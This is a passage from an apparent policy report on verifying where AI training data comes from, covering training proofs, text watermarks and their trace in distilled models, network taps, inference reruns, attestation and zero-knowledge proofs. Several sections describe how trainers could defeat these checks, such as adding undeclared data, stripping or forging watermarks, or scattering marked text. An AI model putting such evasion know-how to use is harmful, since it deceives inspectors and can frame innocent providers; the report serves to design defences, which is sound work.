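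They tried the method on GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 stretches of about 490 million each, and then tried several ways of cheating:

- **Joining two training runs.** This hides whatever the second run learned before the join. The parameters changed abruptly at that point, and the later checkpoints had no memory of the earlier text.
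- **Inventing checkpoints to smooth over the jump.** The invented checkpoints failed the memorisation test.
- **Skipping some of the declared text.** The test picked this up even when only 5% was missing.
- **Adding undeclared text to one stretch.** The memorisation test missed this, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't have. But adding 5% of computer code, about 25 million tokens, made the parameters move suspiciously far, and retraining the stretch confirmed that something was wrong.

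Added text is the main concern because a hidden stockpile would enter the training run this way. Choi and colleagues admit that their method would miss a modest amount of it in a few stretches. A set as small as the thousand worked examples described earlier could plausibly go undetected. A trainer might also leave out some declared text to make room for the hidden text, so that the parameters move a normal distance. The test for skipped text should help detect this, but the researchers warn that combined attacks may defeat checks that catch each one separately.

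The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist until the model writes it and so can't determine the order in advance. This is a serious gap now that developers use so much reinforcement learning. The verifier also needs similar hardware for the retraining and full access to the company's data and model.

The test also doesn't show where the data came from. If a trainer declares all 100 billion tokens but falsely claims that people wrote them, every check passes. The tag and the test are therefore more useful together. The test makes it risky to leave a large dataset out of the declaration, and an inspector can compare a declared dataset with the hashes that providers kept when they signed their tags. This comparison would still not detect rephrased text.

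### Later work on training proofs

Different types of chip round numbers slightly differently, so a verifier who repeats part of a training run usually gets a slightly different model. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest trainer might hide something within that tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). In their method, the trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results, and records how it rounded the close cases. With this record, a verifier using a different type of Nvidia chip could reproduce the training of a GPT-2 model exactly.

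Other researchers want to avoid showing the verifier any data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues had the trainer prove mathematically that it had trained correctly on a dataset it had committed to. The proof took a fraction of a second to check but about 15 minutes per training step to produce, for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run with as many steps as the GPT-2 experiment would need about six months, and Llama 3.1 405B is some 40,000 times larger than the image model.

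*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN's independent Scientific Advisory Board, lists the provenance of training data among the things that can be verified today or in the near future, citing the paper by Choi and colleagues. That looks optimistic for a dispute between rival states, because Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal with no proof of robustness, and the largest model in their main experiments had 1 billion parameters.

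## Watermarks that survive in the text and in the trained model

A watermark is embedded in the choice of words, so a customer can't simply delete it like a signed tag. It can also expose generated text that a trainer passes off as human-written. If a company trains a model on watermarked text and then hides the dataset, the model may still carry a trace of the watermark.

### Counting favoured words

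*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the simplest text watermark. Before the model picks each token, a program combines a secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. It then makes the favoured tokens somewhat more likely. The division changes with the preceding text, so no single word becomes suspiciously common.

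The detector repeats the sorting with the same key and counts the favoured tokens. It doesn't need the model. The test is:

*z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)*

Here *s* is the number of favoured tokens, *T* is the total, and *γ* is the share expected by chance. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the program favours half the vocabulary at each step. Unmarked text should contain about 100 favoured tokens. If the detector counts 130, then *z* = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. Unmarked text scores above 4 only about 3 times in 100,000.

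That is good enough for one answer, but an inspector who tested each of the 50 million answers in the earlier example would get about 1,500 false alarms even if none of the answers had a watermark. Pooling the answers would be better. Over 10 million tokens, a favoured share of only 50.1% gives a *z* of 6.3, provided the detector counts repeated phrases only once.

### How SynthID-Text picks a word

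Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can mark text without making any word more likely on average. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe it as a tournament. With three rounds, it works like this:

1. A program hashes the last four tokens together with the secret key. The result looks like a random number.
2. From that number, it gives every word a score of 0 or 1 for each round.
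3. The model draws eight candidates using its normal probabilities. After "The evening was", it might draw "quiet" four times, "calm" three times and "warm" once.
4. The program pairs the candidates at random. The higher score wins each match, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner of the third round becomes the next word.

A likely word enters the tournament more often, so it still tends to win. Averaged over all possible keys, each word comes out exactly as often as it would without the watermark. The detector recalculates and averages the scores of the words in a text. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text somewhat more. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which give the detector more evidence per word than fewer rounds would.

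Google tested watermarking on real users by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model. Across about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On a smaller model, the watermark slowed generation by 0.57%.

Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, and OpenAI has promised to extend its provenance signals to text, according to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026). Claude models released since 2 August 2026 use a version of SynthID-Text, which Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) presents as a way to comply with the EU's marking duty. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark covers text sold through its developer interface and other companies'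 clouds. An agreement would need watermarks on such text, because bulk jobs rarely go through a chat window. Dathathri and colleagues describe Google's deployment only in the Gemini chatbots, and it is unclear whether Google also marks the text it sells to developers.

### A trace in the trained model

The most important finding for an agreement comes from Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They made six versions of this dataset, ranging from no watermarked text to entirely watermarked text, and trained an older Llama model on each.

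They then checked whether the student had picked up the teacher's preference for certain tokens. If testers have the student's weights, they can feed the student marked text and record which token it predicts at each point. If they can only send it prompts, they have to score its answers, which is less sensitive. Testing also works much better if the teacher's provider has kept the outputs it suspects the student trained on.

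| What the tester has | Marked share of the training data | Probability of such a result by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Student's weights and the teacher's original outputs | 1% | Below 10^-30 |
| Student's answers and the teacher's original outputs | 1% | Below 10^-10 |
| Student's weights only | 5% | Below 10^-5 |
| Student's weights only | 10% | Below 10^-10 |
| Student's answers only | 10% | Below 10^-5 |

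The marked text in the third row came to only about 700,000 tokens. No reporting threshold discussed so far is low enough to cover a dataset that small, so traces could reveal some of the cases that declarations miss.

A model tends to repeat words from its prompt, so if the prompt contains marked text, the answer will contain favoured tokens even if the model never trained on marked text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) gives this as the reason for excluding tokens that the model could have copied. When Sander and colleagues skipped this step, their test of answers falsely detected a watermark in a model that had not trained on marked text, with an average p-value below 10^-30. An error like that could start a serious dispute between rival states.

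The strength of the trace also depends on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses to sort the vocabulary. When a student was trained entirely on marked text, a test of its answers gave a p-value of about 10^-44 with one token, 10^-10 with two, and about 0.04 with four, which is too high to prove anything. The published experiments with SynthID-Text use four tokens, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed its setting. The trace is also weaker across languages. A student trained on marked English text gave a very strong result in English but much weaker ones in other languages, the weakest with a p-value of about 0.01.

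All these students were existing models given some extra training, so the results may not carry over to a model trained from scratch. In a dataset the size of Llama 3.1's, output from the 100-billion-token job would make up about 0.6% of the total, less than any marked share in the table.

### Distillation results from 2026

Later experiments used worked mathematical reasoning, the kind of data that companies want most. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve problems under three watermarks, including SynthID-Text. They kept roughly 2,000 to 2,400 correct solutions for each watermark and trained a 3-billion-parameter student model on them. All three watermarks left a clear trace in the student. For the TextSeal watermark, developed at Meta, the probability of a trace at least that strong arising by chance was 3.7 × 10^-110.

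That number would be less conclusive in practice, because the testers had both the student's weights and the exact solutions it trained on. A provider would have those solutions only if it stored its customers' outputs, which creates the stockpile problem described earlier. The watermark did not make the data noticeably less useful. Students trained on SynthID-marked solutions scored 75.2% on school mathematics problems, against 75.5% for those trained on unmarked ones.

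Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, tackled the harder case in which the tester sees only the suspect's answers and doesn't know what it trained on. Their method has five steps:

1. The tester collects the suspect's answers to a set of questions.
2. The teacher answers similar questions under its real key and under many decoy keys that it has never used with customers.
3. For each set of answers, a program calculates how the parameters of a small, fixed model would have to change to make those answers more likely.
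4. It removes the changes that answers from unmarked models also produce, since these reflect the subject and the format.
5. It ranks the keys by how closely what remains matches the suspect's answers.

The real key has a one in a thousand chance of ranking above 999 decoys by luck. At this threshold, the method detected 79% of student models when the watermark used one preceding token and 45% when it used three, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the best earlier test. It still missed more than half of the students in the three-token setting, and a verifier who screened 10,000 innocent models would wrongly flag about ten of them.

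A mark can pass to a student model even if the student never sees the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only gave numerical scores to the student's answers, yet the student picked up a detectable pattern in its writing and problem solving. This matters for the earlier example of a strong model that only grades a weaker one's work. But the provider would have to build the mark into the scores deliberately, since ordinary text watermarks rely on word choice and the scores contain no words.

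Another approach is to plant invented facts. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) add passages about a made-up entity to a dataset, so that a model trained on it memorises details it could hardly have learned elsewhere. A tester then only has to ask the model about them. This could suit a dataset whose owner expects it to be stolen, but a provider can hardly put false statements in its customers' answers.

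### Hiding a source and framing an innocent one

Forging a watermark is probably worse for an arms control agreement than removing one. Removal hides where the text came from, which leaves inspectors about where they would have been without watermarks. A forged watermark can make an innocent provider or trainer look guilty, and could persuade a government that its rival is cheating.

*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) reports that an attacker could do either for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. The attacks targeted watermarks that favour certain tokens, so the figures may not hold for SynthID-Text, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their method is also vulnerable to both attacks. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely, but a complete rewrite will.

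Mixing marked text with other text also weakens detection. In *TextSeal*, a test of the whole document could no longer find 400 marked tokens once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. A search for marked passages still found them in a 12,000-token document, but it failed when the researchers split the 400 tokens into five pieces and scattered them through an 8,000-token document.

The trace in a trained model seems harder to erase. Sander and colleagues gave one of their students a second round of training on human-written text. The probability of a chance result rose from 10^-15 to 10^-8, which is still strong evidence. Chang and colleagues found that their test still worked after the student was compressed or given further reinforcement learning. More training on clean text weakened the test, but the trace remained easy to find in the weights. A state could therefore do a lot to hide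 a trace if it expects inspectors to see only its models' answers, so access to the weights would be worth negotiating for.

Even a genuine trace doesn't show who is responsible. A laboratory might have trained on web pages that contain Claude's text, or paid people to write examples and received a chatbot's answers instead. A rival could also plant marked text in a public dataset that the laboratory was likely to use. Claude's translations carry the mark too, so a trainer who used Claude to translate human-written books would appear to hold a large generated dataset. An inspector who finds a trace should ask for the trainer's records before accusing anyone.

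### Who holds the key

SynthID-Text and similar methods use the same key to make and detect a mark, so anyone who can check text independently can also forge the mark. Digital signatures don't have this problem, because a public key can only check signatures.

| Who can test text | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only the provider | The key is easiest to protect | Rivals have to trust the provider's answers |
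| Inspectors, through the provider's detector | The provider keeps the key | The provider sees the text they are checking |
| Inspectors who hold the key | They can test confidential data where it is stored | A leaked key lets others forge the mark |
| Everyone, through a public detector | No government controls the evidence | Forgers can check whether their imitations work |

Anthropic has chosen something close to the second option. As of early September, its detector was in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some other groups. Anthropic plans to widen access over time, but most people still can't test for the mark (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*).

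A public detector would make it easier to catch a government or company that lied about a result. It could limit how many texts each user submits and answer only yes or no, which would slow forgers but not stop them. In principle, a model could hide a digital signature in its word choices that anyone could check but only the provider could produce. Such a signature would probably need more text and break more easily when someone edits the text.

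The third option seems best for inspections between rivals, with the detector running on a sealed machine at the trainer's site. The inspectors would load the key and learn only the score. The trainer's data would stay on the site and the trainer would never see the key, but both sides would still have to trust the machine.

The provider should also give the authority a hash of its key before using the key. Otherwise, the provider could try thousands of keys on a rival's model and present whichever one happened to score well. A separate key for each large job would help inspectors, since Claude's current mark doesn't identify the customer. The detector would then need a stricter standard, because testing 1,000 keys, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, would give about a 1% chance of at least one false match.

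Someone also has to confirm that a provider watermarks its text at all, which outsiders have found difficult. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. He asked the model to copy a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four words. With a watermark, the choice should depend on the number just before it. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says it marks.

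A redesigned test found that the probability of the preferred word varied by 0.57 across numbers on Fable, against 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the plan set in advance. An unmarked open model also varied by 0.59 on a similar test. Anthropic later began marking the other two Claude models, and one then showed the same pattern as Fable. The watermark is probably real, but a treaty body shouldn't have to rely on such indirect evidence. It could buy text through ordinary accounts, mix it with human-written text, and check whether the provider's detector can tell them apart.

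### Code, mathematics and the cost in quality

A watermark can work only where more than one next token would make sense. After "2 + 2 =" only one does, and much of a computer program is nearly as constrained. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the mark than other text. Very short answers may carry none. *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* in The Indian Express reports that Claude's mark applies only to text longer than 200 tokens.

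In the 200-token example, 65% of the tokens were favoured. Suppose that in code only one token in ten involves a free choice, and that the mark works as well as before on those tokens. The overall share falls to 51.5%, and by the same formula the detector needs 20,000 tokens to reach the same *z*, a hundred times as many. The detector is therefore useless on a short program, but a stockpile of billions of tokens is easily large enough. Worked mathematics is easier to mark than it first appears, because the explanations between the equations leave plenty of choice, as the *TextSeal* and *Watermark Basins* experiments confirm. A dataset of bare final answers would be much harder to mark.

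The loss of quality from watermarking seems small. In *TextSeal*, the watermark left the average score on 12 benchmarks unchanged at 70.6%, and people had no clear preference between marked and unmarked answers in 79% of 6,000 comparisons. The score on one programming test fell from 97.0% to 93.3% because the marked programs sometimes left out a line that loads a standard component. The researchers attribute differences of this size to random variation.

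These watermarks may have a bigger drawback for companies that generate training data, because they can make repeated answers to the same question more alike. A company that samples 70 attempts and keeps the correct ones wants the attempts to differ. Honest producers therefore have a reason to ask for an exemption, but an agreement should not grant one, because these are the datasets that most need tracing.

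### When the user controls the watermark

The watermark is usually part of the program that picks words, which is separate from the model's parameters, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with a different program, without the watermark. Google has published SynthID-Text for other developers, but it can't make them use it.

A developer could instead train the model to produce the mark by itself. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) shows that this is possible, but the model loses the ability when someone trains it further on normal text. The technique might help with open models, but it also helps forgers. The paper points out that a model that has learned another provider's mark could produce damaging text that appears to come from that provider.

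A company that generates training data with its own closed model can turn the watermark off just as easily. Like suspicion reports, watermarks are therefore most useful when the provider and the trainer have opposing interests. A developer secretly stockpiling training data for itself, perhaps with its government's help, has no reason to watermark it, and inspectors who later tested the model trained on that data would find no trace of a watermark.

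## Checking a provider's records against its machines

The company under inspection writes its own declarations, storage logs and provenance tags. A hash or signature stops it from changing an entry later, but not from writing a false one. To catch false entries, a verifier needs evidence from the machines themselves, and has to get it without reading customers' conversations or seeing the model's weights.

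Cankaya's MIRI working paper, mentioned earlier for its rule on training data, has the most complete design for checking a provider's records against its machines. It assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together.

### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose a provider runs the 100-billion-token job on a few hundred chips that can reach the outside world only through one set of optical fibres. Cankaya's design works like this:

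1. A device called a network tap copies everything that crosses the fibres, including prompts, answers and file transfers. It hashes the data without interpreting it.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the provider a copy of this signal, so the provider can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The provider keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a manifest linking the hashes to particular answers.
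4. At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The provider must load the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own building.
5. The group contains at least three small clusters. The provider, the verifier and a third party each trust one of them. Every cluster checks the data against the hashes, then runs the declared model again on the recorded prompts and compares the results with the recorded answers.
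6. The clusters also check the agreement's rules, for instance whether the model is on an approved list.
7. They compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if all of them agree. If there is no problem, it may consist of nothing more than the hashes the verifier asked about.

If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the provider fails the check. If a rerun gives a different answer, or the clusters disagree, somebody has to investigate, because the cause could be a software bug or a faulty chip. Cankaya leaves the procedure for that investigation to be negotiated by the two sides.

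The two sides need to trust only a few simple optical parts, not each other's chips. Both sides can inspect these parts, such as splitters made by fusing two glass fibres, under a microscope. The rerun needs fast commercial chips, which are too complicated to inspect. A small trusted device therefore gives these chips the prompt but withholds the recorded answer, so that a tampered chip can't just repeat it.

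Cankaya and colleagues put their taps where the data centre connects to the outside world, so the taps would miss text that a developer generated and trained on in the same building. The working paper suggests that for inference the monitored unit could be as small as a few hundred chips. Taps at that level would record the text on its way to storage. An agreement on generated data would probably need these smaller units, and so many more taps.

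Nobody has built the system, but Cankaya aims for it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. He calls the paper a working draft, invites readers to find its mistakes, and lists basic open questions, such as how to install and power the taps securely. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

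### Why a rerun rarely matches

Running a model twice on the same prompt often produces different text, because chips round their numbers and the sum depends on the order in which they add them. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds the 0.8 to 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

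An AI chip does an enormous number of these additions for each token. Their order depends on the chip's design, the software version and how many other requests the chip is handling. The resulting differences are usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that may change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick the most likely token.

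Their own method compares individual tokens instead of whole answers. The verifier feeds the model the prompt and the recorded answer together, and checks which token the model would have picked next at each position, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the positions at once.

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the provider records the seed, the verifier can reproduce them. Each possible token gets a score, and the highest score wins:

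*score = the model's preference for the token + temperature × random number*

For each token in the provider's records, the verifier subtracts that token's score from the best score it finds. The difference is zero if the provider and the verifier picked the same token, as they did for more than 98% of tokens in the experiments. A difference of 0.05 might come from rounding, but a difference of 5 would be hard to explain that way. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens.

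Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this catches a provider that departs from its declared settings:

- A model with its weights compressed to 4 bits stood out almost perfectly within 300 tokens. (The detection score was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.)
- Compressing only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.
- A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was detectable within a few thousand tokens when both sides used the same hardware and software. With a mixture of chips, the standard test couldn't reliably detect it in one of the three models.

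An entirely different model should be easier to spot than any of these.

A provider can also record a fingerprint of the model's internal values as it generates text. *TOPLOC* (2025) uses the 128 largest values in the final layer. Karvonen and colleagues say that it misses small changes, such as compression, because it uses a single threshold for all models. Their own fingerprint detected weights compressed to 4 bits from two tokens. In their hardest test, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for *TOPLOC*. At 7.25 bytes per token, the fingerprints for the 100-billion-token job would fill 725 gigabytes, more than three times the size of the text.

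More seriously for declarations, a fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text but not that the model wrote it, because running a model over someone else's text also produces a valid fingerprint. The seed check is better evidence that the model wrote the text because it tests the choice of each token.

### Matching every bit

As with training proofs, a tolerance for small differences leaves room to hide things, and it also gives a dishonest provider an excuse when a check fails. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifiers can usually do without the tolerance. In his tests, the same request gave identical results to the last bit when he kept five things the same:

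- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the model is divided among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch, meaning those the chip processes together.

Only the batch size changes while a model is serving customers, so logging it adds one whole number per step. The log also needs the seed and the other sampling settings.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how Nvidia's chips round numbers. Its results exactly matched those of four types of chip for one of the two main parts of a model's layers. For the other part, attention, which is more complicated, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in a test on 4,000 tokens.

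Cankaya tested the method only on Nvidia chips and only for inference. His program doesn't yet imitate mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading ones. When run on real chips, these models gave identical results every time, except for Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose software adds some numbers in whatever order they arrive.

Exact matching could also help to measure volume. Suppose a provider claims that a chip was answering eight requests at once when it was answering sixteen. A rerun at the claimed batch size of eight will usually give results with different last digits, which is evidence that the chip was also answering unreported requests. This test isn't completely reliable, because some neighbouring batch sizes give the same digits. DeepSeek's newer software is designed to give the same digits at every batch size, which makes reruns simpler but removes this evidence. Cankaya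 suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on the batch size.

### How many answers to check

A verifier can't rerun everything. If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

*P = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

If 0.1% of records are false and the verifier checks 3,000, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. As noted for storage logs, the total number of records doesn't affect this chance.

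However, the thresholds in earlier sections are amounts of text, not percentages. At its early 2025 rate, DeepSeek's service would generate about 61 trillion tokens a year, and 0.1% of that would be 61 billion tokens, about six times the suggested threshold of 10 billion. The table shows a verifier's chance of finding falsely recorded text in a service of that size, assuming records of equal length.

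| Records checked in a year | If 0.1% of the text is falsely recorded | If 10 billion tokens are falsely recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 39% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 80% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Reaching 95% in the last column takes about 18,400 checks a year, or 50 a day. A provider as big as Google, which processes 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, would need about a million checks a year if it had DeepSeek's mix of reading and writing.

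Rerunning even a million requests a year looks feasible. By Cankaya's figures, rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters would occupy about three server processors for a day. He expects imitating the rounding to make this at least ten times slower. If it were ten times slower, a million requests a year would need about 30 processors, or about 460 if each request ran to 100,000 tokens.

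The same sample could give a rough estimate of total output, providing an independent check that the developers' own monthly sums lack. Suppose the verifier receives 10 million hashes in a month, opens 3,000 of them, and finds an average of 10,000 output tokens behind each. The estimated total is then about 100 billion tokens. If the standard deviation of the token counts is about equal to their average, the estimate should usually fall within 4% of the truth. That would expose a provider that declared only half its output. But for a service writing 5 trillion tokens a month, a 4% margin is 200 billion tokens, which is far too coarse to reveal a single job.

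### Signed reports from the chip

The chips themselves could supply the evidence. Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer can then confirm remotely which program is running.

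*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current enclave in which an Intel processor and an Nvidia AI chip each produce a signed report. The AI chip releases the keys for the protected session only after the reports pass verification. An approved program inside the enclave could count the tokens and sign the monthly total, so nobody would have to rerun anything.

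*Beyond Training* (2026) rates attestation of inference as one of five main levers in an agreement between states, but only as a supporting measure under a single country's rules. Cankaya doesn't want agreements between rival states to rely on it, because he doubts those states would trust commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, let alone the manufacturers' own.

The published evidence favours Cankaya. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting facts about AI models, assumes that the chips are sound and leaves physical attacks out of scope. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia also excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from its H100's protections. But a provider under an agreement owns the building and can open the machines.

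Researchers have broken several enclaves. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, lists three attacks through the computer's memory, all from security conferences in 2025 and 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to extract the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first generation of these processors. Someone with that secret could presumably sign a report about a program that never ran.

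Attestation still seems worth using as an extra check, since the hardware is already on sale. But it looks most reliable where the parties have some trust in each other and in the manufacturer. This is nearly the reverse of the ranking in *Beyond Training*.

### Proofs that hide the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier wouldn't have to trust any of the provider's chips. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. After the model answers a prompt, the provider computes a proof that those weights produce that answer from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

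These proofs used to be impractically slow for large models. Cankaya's working paper cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic and several partners released one, FlashProve, which is described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other, which proves every token of a reply but doesn't hide the model's weights.

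| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing time, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
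| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two figures for computing time use different baselines, so they don't show which system is faster.

Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Proving the whole 100-billion-token job would cost about $1.6 million, some 50 times as much as the chips that generated it, and the proofs would fill 3.5 petabytes. A verifier who samples needs far fewer proofs, and proving 3,000 random requests would cost $192.

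With sampling, the bigger obstacle is that both systems prove a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, which companies don't normally run. Solberg's whole-number model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position. A provider would have to serve customers the whole-number model, or the proofs would describe a computation that nobody used. Serving that model might be acceptable for bulk jobs. On two standard tests, the whole-number versions of two Qwen models scored within two points of the originals.

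Another limitation of FlashProve is that it assumes the model picks tokens without any randomness, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). It therefore can't check the repeated sampling described earlier, which needs randomness to produce different attempts at the same problem. Sable can check random choices if the seed is fixed in advance.

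*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that requires less computation and checks only one path through the network. Committing to a 7-billion-parameter model's computation takes 5.8 milliseconds with this method, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove it. The verifier sees the weights along the checked path, so a company with a secret model would probably object.

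Cankaya's second choice is zero-knowledge proofs, which would replace the sealed computers if the proofs mature. FlashProve is not yet mature. Its developers call it an unmaintained research prototype, and Ticong says Anthropic has announced no plans to build FlashProve into its commercial Claude services.

### Purpose and undeclared sites

If all this worked, a verifier could establish that the declared model produced the declared amount of text, within the margins above, but not how the text will be used. Suppose the 100 billion tokens are worked mathematics, the developer declares that they are for testing, and every sampled answer matches its rerun. The answers would also match if the developer were stockpiling training data, because the computation is the same. The developer may not have decided yet how to use the text.

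Cankaya accepts that purpose is hard to define in a program and that identifying it requires judgement, so he suggests letting AI "inspector agents" read the sampled records inside the sealed room. One such agent has been able to tell from measurements such as power and memory use whether a machine was training or running a model, but that is a much easier question. An agent might notice that a job declared as customer service consists of thousands of similar programming exercises, but it couldn't distinguish a test set from a training set if the two contained the same files.

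Verifiers could re-examine old records once they have better software, but only if the provider has kept the text. Requiring providers to keep it would create the stockpile discussed under storage logs.

The taps also record only the machines they are attached to. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computers from the scope of their design, and reruns, attestation and proofs don't find them either. At the speeds given earlier, sixteen H100s in an office could generate 10 billion tokens in under three days. The 95% figure from 3,000 clean checks applies only to the sites on the provider's list.

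## What the records would expose

Somebody has to hold a provider's records to check them, and many of those records describe people and companies that have nothing to do with stockpiling. The table shows what an outsider could learn from each kind of record proposed so far.

| Record | About users | About customers | About the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume totals | Almost nothing | Size and timing of projects, if listed by customer | Revenue, growth, training schedule |
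| Customer identity | Names and identity documents of individual developers | Owners, suppliers, a reseller's client list | Its most valuable accounts |
| Storage sites | Little | Where their best data is | Partners and data centres |
| Dataset tags | Little | Who ordered what, and for what use | Which models it learns from, and how much output it rejects |
| Content samples | Illnesses, legal trouble, passwords | Source code, business plans | Hidden reasoning, training methods |

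Storage logs would also be useful to thieves, since they list valuable datasets with their addresses. Content samples are the most sensitive records and can even be used as training data. A verifier who took away 3,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would have 30 million tokens of a provider's output, several times as much as the thousand worked examples that improved a model's mathematics in the earlier experiment. This is another reason to keep samples inside a sealed room at the provider's site.

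### Reading a company's plans from its monthly totals

Volume totals contain no text, but a rival can still learn a lot from them. Suppose a made-up provider files these monthly returns, in billions of output tokens:

| Month | Answers to customers | Testing | Reinforcement learning and data production |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 500 | 10 | 40 |
| February | 510 | 10 | 45 |
| March | 640 | 12 | 300 |
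| April | 655 | 15 | 420 |
| May | 665 | 90 | 60 |

The rival needs a price to estimate revenue. Publishers suing OpenAI used its published prices to calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. At three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly $10 per million tokens. At that price, the made-up provider earned about $5 million in January and $6.65 million in May.

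Answers to customers normally grow by 10 to 15 billion tokens a month, but in March they grew by 130 billion. The extra 120 billion or so probably came from a large new client worth about $1.2 million a month. If an insurer had just announced that an AI model would review its old claims, a rival could guess who the client was and offer it a lower price.

The last column suggests that the provider trained a model in March and April. Testing rose sixfold in May, so a release may be close, and the rival could hurry its own model out first.

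These inferences could be wrong. Large clients get discounts, several small clients might explain the jump in March, and subscribers pay a flat fee however much they generate. But a rival that collects a year of returns can correct many of its mistakes.

### When a court made OpenAI keep deleted chats

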